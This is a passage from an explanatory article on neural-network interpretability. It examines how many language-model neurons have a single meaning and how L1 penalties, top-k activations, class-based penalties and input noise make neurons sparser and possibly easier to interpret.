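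Cammarata cautions that the percentage depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and above all on how far the audit goes into weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the small samples he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted. Audit errors can also make neurons look less interpretable than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", but the audit tool missed the connection because it only looked at the preceding text.

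### From 1.7% to 70% in the same model

The audit of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, is easier to compare with earlier work. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of the model's neurons as interpretable. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling alone is about four percentage points. The model hasn't changed, so the whole increase comes from how he and his colleagues examine and judge the neurons.

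The 2023 standard was demanding in some respects. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a GPT-4-written explanation that scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure, or about 5,200 neurons, came from what Cammarata calls the project's "most generous measure". The choice of threshold therefore changed the answer about fivefold.

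A low score could also mean that GPT-4 explained the neuron poorly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose when it revised an explanation after looking for counterexamples. The old figure is therefore the share of neurons that one tool could explain, and the share that can be explained at all may be far higher. The new figure is based on whether a neuron has one main meaning. This is an easier test than predicting its activations, because a person may recognise a theme without being able to say exactly when the neuron will fire. thezvi makes a similar point about the popular comparison between 1.7% and 90%, which also compares two different models.

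A researcher who trained a network with noise or a sparsity penalty, scored it with 2026 tools and compared it with a published figure from 2023 could find a large improvement even if the intervention had done nothing. A fair comparison needs the same tools, threshold and unit of counting for both networks.

### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples look polysemantic to him.

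The objection is serious because a long enough description can make almost any collection look unified. One neuron in the essay responds to people feeling vindicated because something cheap has outperformed its costly rival. That may well be a single concept to the network, but a reader has no independent way to tell whether the description identifies one concept or combines several smaller ones. Cammarata also proposes that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should treat them as a group that belongs together. Under that rule, some neurons that earlier researchers would have called polysemantic count as interpretable because the category has changed.

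Whether the looser rule is good enough depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know roughly what a neuron does may only need "the *Titanic*, and sometimes other voyages". But an engineer who uses the neuron to detect the *Titanic* will get false positives from steam engines. A penalty that removed the weak activations would help the engineer, even if Cammarata is right that those activations are all related to the neuron's main meaning.

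Nanda's worry about incomplete explanations would remain even with a strict definition. Suppose 3% of poles are not understood and an explanation of some behaviour involves 100 poles drawn at random. The chance that all of them are understood is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Real circuits are not random draws, and one obscure pole may not matter much. But someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour needs to know what the obscure poles do and what the familiar ones do in combination. Cammarata expects something like this for deception, which he thinks probably has building blocks that researchers will have to find by looking, rather than a single deception neuron.

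Another reply concerns the texts on which researchers test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) starts from the point that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. A description that works on ordinary text could leave out those situations. An average over common inputs would barely show the gap, because the inputs that expose it are by definition rare.

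### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up paper, partly addresses the complaint that a theme is too easy to find. It tests whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can predict what those neurons do. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent check.

The paper starts from a neuron's function rather than the similarity of the texts that activate it. For each case in which a neuron is active, the paper traces which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. It then groups cases with similar connections into "modes." Most neurons have one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

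AI agents then experiment on each neuron and write a description, which the researchers test in several ways.

- A judge model reads the description and decides whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model uses the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, where those activations are strong. The researchers remove the real neuron and put the simulated values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
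- A model writes new text designed to activate the neuron. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative of these results. Random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado, so a judge could do well on that comparison without knowing whether the neuron also responds to related topics. Passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains would be a harder test. The simulation result is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that. Recovering 73% of the 0.008 would undo about 0.006, leaving some of the neuron's effect unexplained even where it fires strongly.

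Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay's title. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can cover. A neuron with two functions could fit this claim and still be a good target for an intervention that tries to give each function its own neuron.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

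Short descriptions are less useful if every prediction depends on a huge number of neurons. In a conference paper that preceded the Goodfire essay, Arora and colleagues addressed this by looking for circuits, the sets of units that carry out a particular task. A good circuit is sparse (it has few units) and faithful (those units reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the task). Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoder features over neurons, but Arora and colleagues closed the gap by changing how they built the circuits. They then used neurons to trace circuits from start to finish without training an autoencoder.

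The result weakens one argument for intervening, since the ordinary neurons did as well as features trained to be sparse. But it does not show that either kind of unit has a single meaning, because a circuit of 50 polysemantic neurons is as sparse as a circuit of 50 monosemantic ones. A sparsity penalty might still make the neurons in a circuit easier to describe.

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity across all predictions instead of single tasks. In their model, a mixture of experts, each layer divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

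inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and found a less tidy picture. The Goodfire measurement leaves out an extra expert that processes every token. Including it, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the active neurons together, needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, the share falls with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

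A larger number of active neurons makes a complete explanation of a prediction longer, though it does not make any one neuron harder to understand. It also suggests that making a model bigger will not leave few enough active neurons for a person to read through. A penalty that reduced the number of active neurons would still be useful, provided that the remaining neurons did not take on more meanings.

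The critique also raises a problem with the baseline. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked very selective when measured only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. If an expert receives mostly legal text, many of its neurons will seem to specialise in legal text whatever they compute. The test has not yet covered the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. Cammarata also says his audits gave roughly similar results with and without experts. Still, the router is a form of sparsity that designers built in, so a mixture-of-experts model is not a clean example of training without intervention.

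### Looking at what neurons write

Much of the disagreement about what neurons mean concerns the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at their outputs instead. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so its effect can be simpler than the set of inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's activations did not mention the name.

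In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that added one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another would not count. The result is still evidence of a weakness in scores such as clarity. The "John" neuron would probably have low clarity, but a training method that raised clarity by splitting it in two would replace a shared function that already made sense.

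Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect little arbitrary packing in transformer MLP layers. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Linsefors also points to a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This result is suggestive, but such a method could miss or merge components.

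If Linsefors is right, MLP activations contain little superposition for a penalty to remove. The penalty could still make neurons more selective by suppressing weak activations or trimming offshoots, so an experiment would have to check which of these had happened before concluding that the penalty reduced superposition.

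## How does a penalty on activations make neurons more selective?

A neuron is selective if it is active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. A penalty on activations encourages selectivity by adding to the loss whenever a neuron is active, so the neuron tends to stay active only on inputs where its activity improves the network's predictions. The penalty can remove a weak response to cars from a neuron that responds mainly to cats, but it can also leave a neuron that responds strongly to both.

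### The L1 loss and its gradient

For a single input, the loss with an L1 penalty is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

where *L*_task is the ordinary prediction error, *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, and the coefficient *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a number increases, and training moves each weight and bias in the opposite direction. For an active ReLU neuron, the gradient with respect to its activation is

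$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial a_j} + \lambda$$

An L1 penalty contributes the same *λ* to the gradient whether the activation is 0.01 or 10. An L2 penalty, which adds *λa*² to the loss, contributes 2*λa* to the gradient. This becomes very small as the activation approaches zero, so an L2 penalty shrinks activations but rarely makes them zero.

The penalty lowers a neuron's activation by changing its weights and bias. While the neuron is active, the penalty's gradient is *λ* for the bias and *λx*ᵢ for the weight on input *x*ᵢ. The penalty therefore lowers the bias, lowers the weights on positive inputs and raises those on negative ones, which weakens the neuron's response to similar examples. The task loss has the opposite effect where the response improves predictions. If a neuron's response to cats reduces the task loss by more than *λ* per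 unit of activation and its response to cars reduces it by less, the response to cars will tend to disappear.

### Why weak activations disappear and strong ones shrink

Suppose that the best activation for a neuron on some input would be *t* without a penalty, and that the error grows as the activation *a* moves away from *t*. With a coefficient of 0.5, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-t)^2 + 0.5\,|a|$$

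For a positive *a*, the gradient is *a* − *t* + 0.5, which is zero at *a* = *t* − 0.5. If *t* is 2, the best activation is 1.5. If *t* is 0.3, the formula gives −0.2, but the gradient changes sign at zero, so the best activation is exactly 0. The table compares this with an L2 penalty of 0.25*a*², which gives *a* = *t*/1.5.

| Activation without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
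| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

A neuron with an activation of 2 for cats and 0.3 for cars would end up responding only to cats. A neuron with an activation of 2 for both would drop to 1.5 for both and be no more selective than before. In a real network, the same weights determine the activations on every input, so training can't adjust each activation separately, as this calculation does.

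The reduction from 2 to 1.5 is a side effect, because the strong activation didn't need to change. The next layer can partly correct it with larger weights. Multiplying by 4/3 turns 1.5 back into 2, but an activation that L1 reduced from 1 to 0.5 only rises to 0.67. L1 subtracts the same amount from every strong activation, so no single multiplier can restore activations of different sizes.

### Why L1 lines features up with neurons

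An L1 penalty can also affect which neurons carry which features. As in the earlier rotation example, a single active feature has a lower L1 penalty when one neuron carries it than when two share it. Now suppose that two features can be active together, and that each is either absent or present with strength 1. In the aligned layout, each neuron carries one feature. In the layout rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries the difference between the features and the other carries their sum, both divided by √2. The neurons are signed, meaning their activations can be negative, so both layouts keep all the information and only the penalty can distinguish them.

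If both features are present, the activations are (1, 1) in the aligned layout and (0, 1.41) in the rotated one.

| Features present | L1, aligned | L1, rotated | Sum of squares, either layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the sum of squares is the same in both layouts and an L2 penalty doesn't push features to line up with neurons. An L1 penalty is lower for the aligned layout when one feature is present, but lower for the rotated layout when both are. If exactly one feature is present on a share *s* of inputs and both on a share *j*, the average L1 penalty is *s* + 2*j* for the aligned layout and 1.41(*s* + *j*) for the rotated one. The aligned layout therefore has the lower average penalty when *j* is less than about 0.71*s*.

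Two unrelated features usually meet this condition. If each is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, exactly one is present on 18% and both on 1%. Independent features that are equally common meet the condition as long as each is present on less than about 59% of inputs. Features that tend to appear together may not meet it. If fur and whiskers appear together on 15% of inputs and just one of them appears on 5%, the average penalty is 0.35 for the aligned layout and 0.28 for the rotated one. L1 would then favour one neuron for "fur and whiskers" and another for the difference between them. The first neuron might be readable as a detector of furry faces, but an auditor would not have a separate neuron for each feature.

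Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, found a similar effect in sparse autoencoders that limit the number of active units. If only one unit can be active and an input contains both fur and whiskers, a merged unit can reconstruct both, but separate units can reconstruct only one. In one experiment, the data contained four concepts, each present 20% of the time, and the autoencoder had three units, of which two could be active. Its units were nearly monosemantic at first, but training moved them towards mixtures of concepts because these reduced the reconstruction error. Having fewer units than concepts would also have encouraged mixing. The theory assumes that concepts are at right angles and that each unit is a simple sum of concepts, so its exact thresholds probably don't apply to real networks. It still supports the general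 point that the effect of limiting activity depends on which features occur together in the data.

### Penalties that come closer to counting active neurons

The most direct way to get few active neurons would be to penalize their number, known as L0. This would not shrink strong activations, since activations of 2 and 0.1 both count as one. However, lowering an activation from 0.30 to 0.29 also leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training can't use the penalty to reduce the number of active neurons. A top-k activation function avoids this problem by fixing the number in advance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that neurons in networks using this method were easier to describe than those in ordinary networks.

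Another option is to replace the count with something smoother. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, cite two earlier methods of this kind. One is an L*q* penalty, which adds up |*a*| raised to a power *q*. When *q* is 0.5, the gradient is 5*λ* at an activation of 0.01 but only 0.25*λ* at an activation of 4, so the penalty mostly affects weak activations. The other uses the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which compares the sum of the activations with their length as a vector. A related quantity is

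$$\frac{\left(\sum_j |a_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This measure equals 3 for three equal activations and any number of zeros, whether the activations are 2 or 0.2. It therefore behaves like a count but changes smoothly as one activation shrinks relative to the others.

### Penalties for each class

Elite BackProp, which Kasioumis and colleagues presented at a 2021 workshop, penalises a neuron for being active on the wrong class of image. They applied it to the filters of an image classifier. A filter is a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image, and its activation here is the average over those positions.

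During training, the method adds up each filter's activations on each class. The *K* filters with the highest totals become that class's "elite" and incur no penalty on images from the class. The other filters incur a penalty of

$$\lambda\,\frac{D_{jc}}{D_{Kc}}\,A_{ij}$$

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the activation of filter *j* on image *i*, *D*ⱼ𝒸 is the filter's total for the image's class, and *D*_K𝒸 is the total of the lowest-ranked elite filter. Suppose *K* is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 on highways. The first two incur no penalty, and the other two have their activations multiplied by 60/80 = 0.75 and 8/80 = 0.1. The penalty is therefore heaviest for filters that narrowly miss the elite, which widens the gap between them and the filters above them.

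A filter can belong to the elite of several classes. A filter that responds to trees could be in the elite for forest roads, highways and streets, so the network doesn't need a separate tree filter for each. But the method assigns filters to classes rather than to concepts, so a filter in the highway elite could respond to both lorries and road signs without incurring any penalty on highway images.

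### Penalties for being active in many contexts

L1 depends on how active a neuron is but not on where its activity falls. Take four equally common topics. A neuron with an average activation of 1 on each topic has the same L1 penalty as one with an average of 4 on one topic and 0 on the others. Entropy distinguishes them:

$$H_j = -\sum_c q_{jc}\log_2 q_{jc}$$

where *q*ⱼ𝒸 is the share of neuron *j*'s total activation that falls in context *c*. The first neuron has an entropy of 2 and the second has an entropy of 0. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses entropy in a similar way as a measure, which is low for a neuron whose strong activations fall on words with related meanings. Adding *H*ⱼ to the loss would turn such a measure into a penalty.

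The result would depend heavily on the choice of contexts. If each word counted as a separate context, the neurons with the lowest entropy would each detect a single word, as many easily described features of random networks do. Heap and colleagues also found that features active on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions, but some of these features in their trained models still had good ones. A penalty on word-level entropy would discourage these exceptions, which are among the more interesting features.

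*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) doesn't use fixed contexts. It represents each activating example by a vector that reflects what the neuron responds to in that example, and adds a loss term that encourages each neuron's vectors to be similar. In a small test on sparse autoencoders, the paper reports more monosemantic units and suggests that they had come to represent single but broader features, with a wider variety of activating examples. If so, the units became more interpretable without becoming more selective. However, the evaluation relied partly on distances between the same vectors, which is close to what the training optimised.

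### How much sparser do networks become?

The clearest evidence from language models comes from Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to make models faster, since a computer can skip the calculations for inactive neurons. They trained models of up to 2 billion parameters from scratch, with ReLU in the MLP layers and an L1 penalty on the activations:

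$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L_n}\sum_{l=1}^{L_n}\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|h^{l}_{mn}\right|$$

Here *h* is the activation of neuron *n* in layer *l* on token *m*, and the penalty averages over *L*ₙ layers, *M* tokens and *N* neurons.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons in each MLP layer. Without a penalty, an average of 911 were active on each token. With a penalty coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average fell to 29, or about 0.5% of the layer. Mean accuracy on seven reasoning and common-sense tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%, while the prediction loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297. A model with SiLU instead of ReLU did slightly better than either, with an accuracy of 47.1% and a loss of 2.240. Part of the recipe's drop in performance therefore comes from switching to ReLU.

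The number of active neurons varied widely around the average of 29, and the tokens with the most active neurons in a layer often had more than ten times that layer's average. Activity was lowest on fragments of web addresses and on contractions such as "doesn", where the next token is easy to predict, and highest on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". These counts show how the model distributes its computation across tokens, not what any one neuron responds to, and the main results concern speed, energy and accuracy rather than interpretability.

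### Do the neurons become easier to interpret?

Kasioumis and colleagues tested whether sparser networks were easier to summarise. They took VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on a large set of photographs, and continued its training with several methods for making activations sparse. They then recorded which filters in one late layer were clearly active on each image and trained a decision tree to predict the classifier's answers from these records. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters A and C are active and B is not, the image shows a highway". The rules' fidelity is the share of images on which the tree agrees with the classifier.

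The target-rate penalty pushes each unit's average activation towards a fixed low level.

| Training method | Hoyer sparsity | Filters used in the rules | Fidelity | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 54 | 57.7% | 86.5% |
| Target-rate penalty | 0.73 | 42 | 59.3% | 87.9% |
| Top-k activation | 0.48 | 48 | 71.2% | 91.9% |
| Elite BackProp | 0.86 | 26 | 72.7% | 89.2% |

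Elite BackProp had the sparsest activations and the shortest, most faithful rules, but sparsity alone does not explain the fidelity. The target-rate penalty made activations much sparser and improved fidelity by less than two points, whereas the top-k activation barely changed sparsity and improved fidelity by more than 13. On road scenes, Elite BackProp and the target-rate penalty both had a sparsity of about 0.93, but their fidelities were 89.9% and 84.4%, respectively.

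Short rules, like sparse circuits, are useful only if the units in them mean something. The evidence that they do is limited to example images, in which filters trained with Elite BackProp responded to smaller and more consistent regions than ordinary filters did. These examples are a reason to test the filters properly, for example with clarity scores or human judges.

The evidence that L1 improves interpretability is better for sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues compared automated interpretability scores for their autoencoder features with scores for the original coordinates of the residual stream and for directions from other standard methods. The autoencoder features scored much higher in early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, and in the final layer they showed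 little improvement.

They also tested the penalty more directly with sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply a name. They replaced some feature values with those from a sentence that had a different name, and counted how many they had to replace before the model's predictions changed accordingly. They needed fewer replacements when the autoencoder was trained with the L1 penalty than when its coefficient was set to zero. This is good evidence that the penalty helped concentrate the relevant information in fewer features. A stronger penalty also made the reconstruction worse, which limited how closely the edited model's predictions could match those for the other sentence.

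These features belong to a second network, which has much more freedom than a model's own neurons because it only has to reproduce existing activations. An informal experiment, *sparse mlp distillation*, comes closer to the original question by training a new MLP layer with an L1 penalty to imitate one from a trained model. Some of the new neurons copied the old ones, while the rest were sparse and "somewhat monosemantic". An autoencoder did better on both monosemanticity and reconstruction.

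Training changes can also affect interpretability in ways that sparsity doesn't measure. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) kept only the strongest units active during training. Several indicators of interpretability improved, but the weights became larger overall instead of sparser. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested a penalty that groups neurons with related functions. The grouping made it easier to find sets of neurons that jointly determined a prediction, but individual neurons did not become more selective for particular classes.

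### Dead neurons and the strength of the penalty

An L1 penalty can push all of a neuron's activations to zero, leaving it dead. Once a ReLU neuron is inactive on all inputs, the gradients of both the task loss and the penalty are zero, so neither can revive it. In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 30% of the neurons, about 1,700 per layer, were dead at the recommended coefficient. Most died in the first 1,000 training steps, before the model had much chance to find a use for them. Accuracy hardly suffered, but the model had fewer neurons left, which could make it harder to give each feature its own neuron.

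Cetin and colleagues tried two remedies for dead neurons. First, they mixed a little random noise into the dead neurons' weights after every step, so that some became active again. This almost eliminated dead neurons, kept the average number of active neurons at 29, and gave an accuracy of 46.6%. Second, they trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then raised it gradually over the next 5,000. This also prevented most neurons from dying, but an average of 108 were active at the end, even though the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one.

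Without the gradual start, much smaller coefficients had drastic effects. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average. Even raising the coefficient from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduced accuracy from 46.2% to 44.8% in one of the paper's comparisons, although its main text describes performance as essentially unchanged up to that point.

Penalty coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Cetin and colleagues average the penalty over neurons, so doubling a layer's width halves the penalty's weight on each neuron. Kasioumis and colleagues sum it over filters and images, so its weight on each filter does not fall as the layer grows. Results from a study that tests only one coefficient may reflect that setting more than L1 in general.

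### Evading the penalty by rescaling

A network can reduce its L1 penalty on activations without becoming sparser. If training halves a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, its activation halves on every input, and doubling its outgoing weights keeps its contribution to the next layer the same. For example, an activation of 2 with an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 6, and so does an activation of 1 with an outgoing weight of 6. The neuron still responds to the same inputs, but its penalty is half as large. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero.

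Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of each feature's weight vector in their autoencoder, so that training can't make the activations smaller by making the vectors longer. An ordinary network usually has no such constraint, but it often has weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Shrinking the activations further requires ever larger outgoing weights, and the effect of weight decay eventually outweighs the reduction in the L1 penalty. Cetin and colleagues used weight decay in all their models. Weight decay limits this rescaling but doesn't rule it out, so the effective strength of an L1 penalty depends partly on the strength of the weight decay.

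Rescaling also makes the average activation a less reliable measure of success than the number of activations that are exactly zero. Smaller incoming weights alone could lower the average, but multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number never turns a nonzero value into zero. The fall from 911 active neurons to 29 is a change in the number of nonzero activations, so rescaling alone can't explain it.

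## Why does noise in the inputs or labels make neurons sparse?

An L1 penalty reduces activity by adding it to the loss. Random noise can have a similar effect without any penalty. If the inputs are noisy, an active neuron passes some of the noise on to the next layer, while a neuron far below its threshold blocks it. Training can therefore reduce the error by keeping a neuron inactive except on inputs where the benefit of its response outweighs the extra noise.

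*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of this effect. It suggests that noisy training could make networks more interpretable, but its experiments measured how many neurons were active, not whether people could understand them.

### Reconstructing clean images from noisy ones

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as cars, cats and frogs. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Bricken and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number, then trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to output the original image:

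$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x+\varepsilon)+b_e), \qquad \tilde{y} = W_d\,h + b_d$$

Here *x* is the clean image, *ε* is the noise and *ỹ* is the reconstruction. The loss is the squared difference between *ỹ* and *x*, so a network that copied its input would also copy the noise. A second version of the task imitated a layer inside a larger network. Its input was 256 numbers that an already trained network had computed from each image.

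### How a negative bias filters out noise

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the noise in that sum is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of *σ* times the length of the neuron's weight vector. Suppose this standard deviation is 1 and the sum would be 0 without noise. The noise makes the sum positive half the time, and ReLU passes it on; otherwise ReLU outputs 0. No negative outputs cancel the positive ones, so the average activation is 0.40 instead of 0.

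If the total would be −2 without noise, the neuron activates only when the noise exceeds 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time. The average activation is then 0.008, so lowering the bias by 2 has reduced the leak by a factor of almost 50.

The lower bias also keeps the neuron inactive on most inputs. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum of inputs, before the bias is added, is normally distributed across images, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the noise, a neuron with a bias of 0 would be active on half of the images, while one with a bias of −2 would be active only on the 2.3% that best match its weights.

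### Three terms hidden in the loss

Bricken and colleagues derived this effect from the loss itself. Take one of the 3,072 output values. Let *r* be the error the network would make without noise, and let *ξ* be the change in the output that the noise causes. The squared error is (*r* − *ξ*)², and its average over the noise is

$$r^2 - 2r\,E[\xi] + E[\xi^2]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, and noise adds the rest. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so *ξ* is the sum of *w*ⱼ*η*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the outgoing weight of neuron *j* and *η*ⱼ is the change in its activation. Substituting this gives

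$$r^2 - 2r\sum_j w_j\,E[\eta_j] + \sum_j w_j^2\,E[\eta_j^2] + \sum_j\sum_{k\neq j} w_j w_k\,E[\eta_j\eta_k]$$

Bricken and colleagues interpret the three added terms as pressures towards a wide margin, sparse activations and specialised weights. The first two terms depend on how far a neuron's total is from zero. The averages below are for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Total without noise | Average change in activation | Average squared change |
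|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.96 |

The margin term depends on the average change, which is largest at the threshold and falls on both sides of it, so it pushes neurons to be either clearly inactive or clearly active. The term isn't strictly a penalty, since its sign depends on *r* and it can reduce the error on some pixels. Bricken and colleagues argue that the network should still make the change as small as possible, because the noise contains no information about the image.

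The sparsity term favours inactive neurons because it depends on the average squared change, which rises from almost nothing for a clearly inactive neuron to almost 1 for a clearly active one. The paper's formula for inactive neurons leaves out the distance to the threshold and would give 0.13 at −2, but active neurons still have the larger penalty. For a neuron that has to be active, the sparsity term conflicts with the margin term, which favours a larger activation, as the paper acknowledges.

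The specialisation term depends on pairs of neurons. All neurons receive the same noisy image, so two neurons with similar incoming weights respond similarly to the noise. Suppose two active neurons each contribute to a pixel with an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the noise in each has a variance of 1. If their incoming weights are identical, the noise in the pixel has a variance of (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. If their incoming weights are at right angles, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The loss is therefore lower when neurons that are active together respond to different parts of the image. If the outgoing weights had opposite signs, shared noise would cancel, so the term does not discourage every kind of overlap.

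Unlike with an L1 penalty, a network can't avoid these terms by rescaling, because rescaling changes a neuron's signal and its noise by the same factor. This holds for noise in the inputs. If researchers add noise deeper in the network, though, earlier layers can reduce its relative effect by making their activations larger.

### Why the classical account fails to predict sparsity

Researchers had already studied what noise adds to the loss. The classical account, which Bricken and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Bishop, assumes that the noise is small enough to treat the network as linear around each input. The average loss is then approximately

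$$\sum_x \lVert x-\bar{y}\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\sum_x \lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$$

where *ȳ* is the output without noise. The Jacobian *J* lists how quickly each output changes as each input changes, and the second term adds up the squares of its entries. According to this formula, noise simply makes the network less sensitive to its inputs.

A ReLU neuron's sensitivity depends only on the sign of its total, because the slope is 1 for any positive total and 0 for any negative one. Lowering the bias of an active neuron from 0.10 to 0.09 therefore leaves the Jacobian unchanged, and the penalty has no gradient to push the bias down further. A penalty on the number of active neurons has the same problem. Training can still reduce the Jacobian by shrinking the weights, but this doesn't require any neuron to become inactive.

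The approximation also treats a neuron with a total of −0.1 as immune to noise, although noise with a standard deviation of 1 would activate it 46% of the time. A strongly negative bias is useful because it makes noise less likely to push the neuron over the threshold. The approximation can't account for this benefit because it assumes the noise is too small to cause a crossing. Averaging over the full range of the noise removes the sudden jump at the threshold. In the table above, the squared change falls gradually from 0.96 to 0.006 as the total decreases, so lowering the total reduces the effect of noise at every point.

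Bricken and colleagues report that adding the Jacobian penalty to the loss, without noise, produced neither sparse activations nor the receptive fields they saw with noise. They are more favourable to the classical account in an appendix, where they point out that inactive neurons contribute nothing to the Jacobian, so a network with fewer active neurons can have a lower penalty. That is true, but it doesn't explain how training would reach such a network if the penalty has no gradient with respect to the biases.

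### How sparse did the networks become?

At the start of training, about half of the neurons were active on a typical input. Training with noise reduced this share, and stronger noise reduced it further. Networks with a lot of noise took longer to become sparse because their weights had to shrink before the negative biases could have much effect. No neurons were dead at this stage on the 256-number version of the task, so the sparsity came from neurons that were active on some inputs and inactive on others.

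The neurons' biases also approached a single negative value, and their weight vectors approached a single length, so almost the same number of neurons was active on every image. When Bricken and colleagues forced all 10,000 neurons to share one bias, performance and sparsity hardly changed. The result resembles a top-k activation, but researchers don't have to choose *k*.

A negative bias also acts much like an L1 penalty. A shared bias of −0.5 would turn totals of 2 and 0.3 into activations of 1.5 and 0, just as an L1 coefficient of 0.5 did in the earlier example. Bricken and colleagues point out that when the neurons' weight vectors are at right angles, the L1 coefficient acts exactly like a negative bias.

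Networks trained with noise mostly stayed sparse after it was removed. In one experiment, networks trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data) with noise, which was then reduced to zero over the next 800. The reconstruction networks stayed about as sparse as before. For networks that classified images, the final share of active neurons was 66% without noise, 55% after training with *σ* = 0.1 and 45% with *σ* = 0.3. Accuracy on new images was slightly higher with noise, at 94.3% compared with 93.4%. Noise may have had a weaker effect on sparsity in the classification networks because classification needs less detail than reconstruction.

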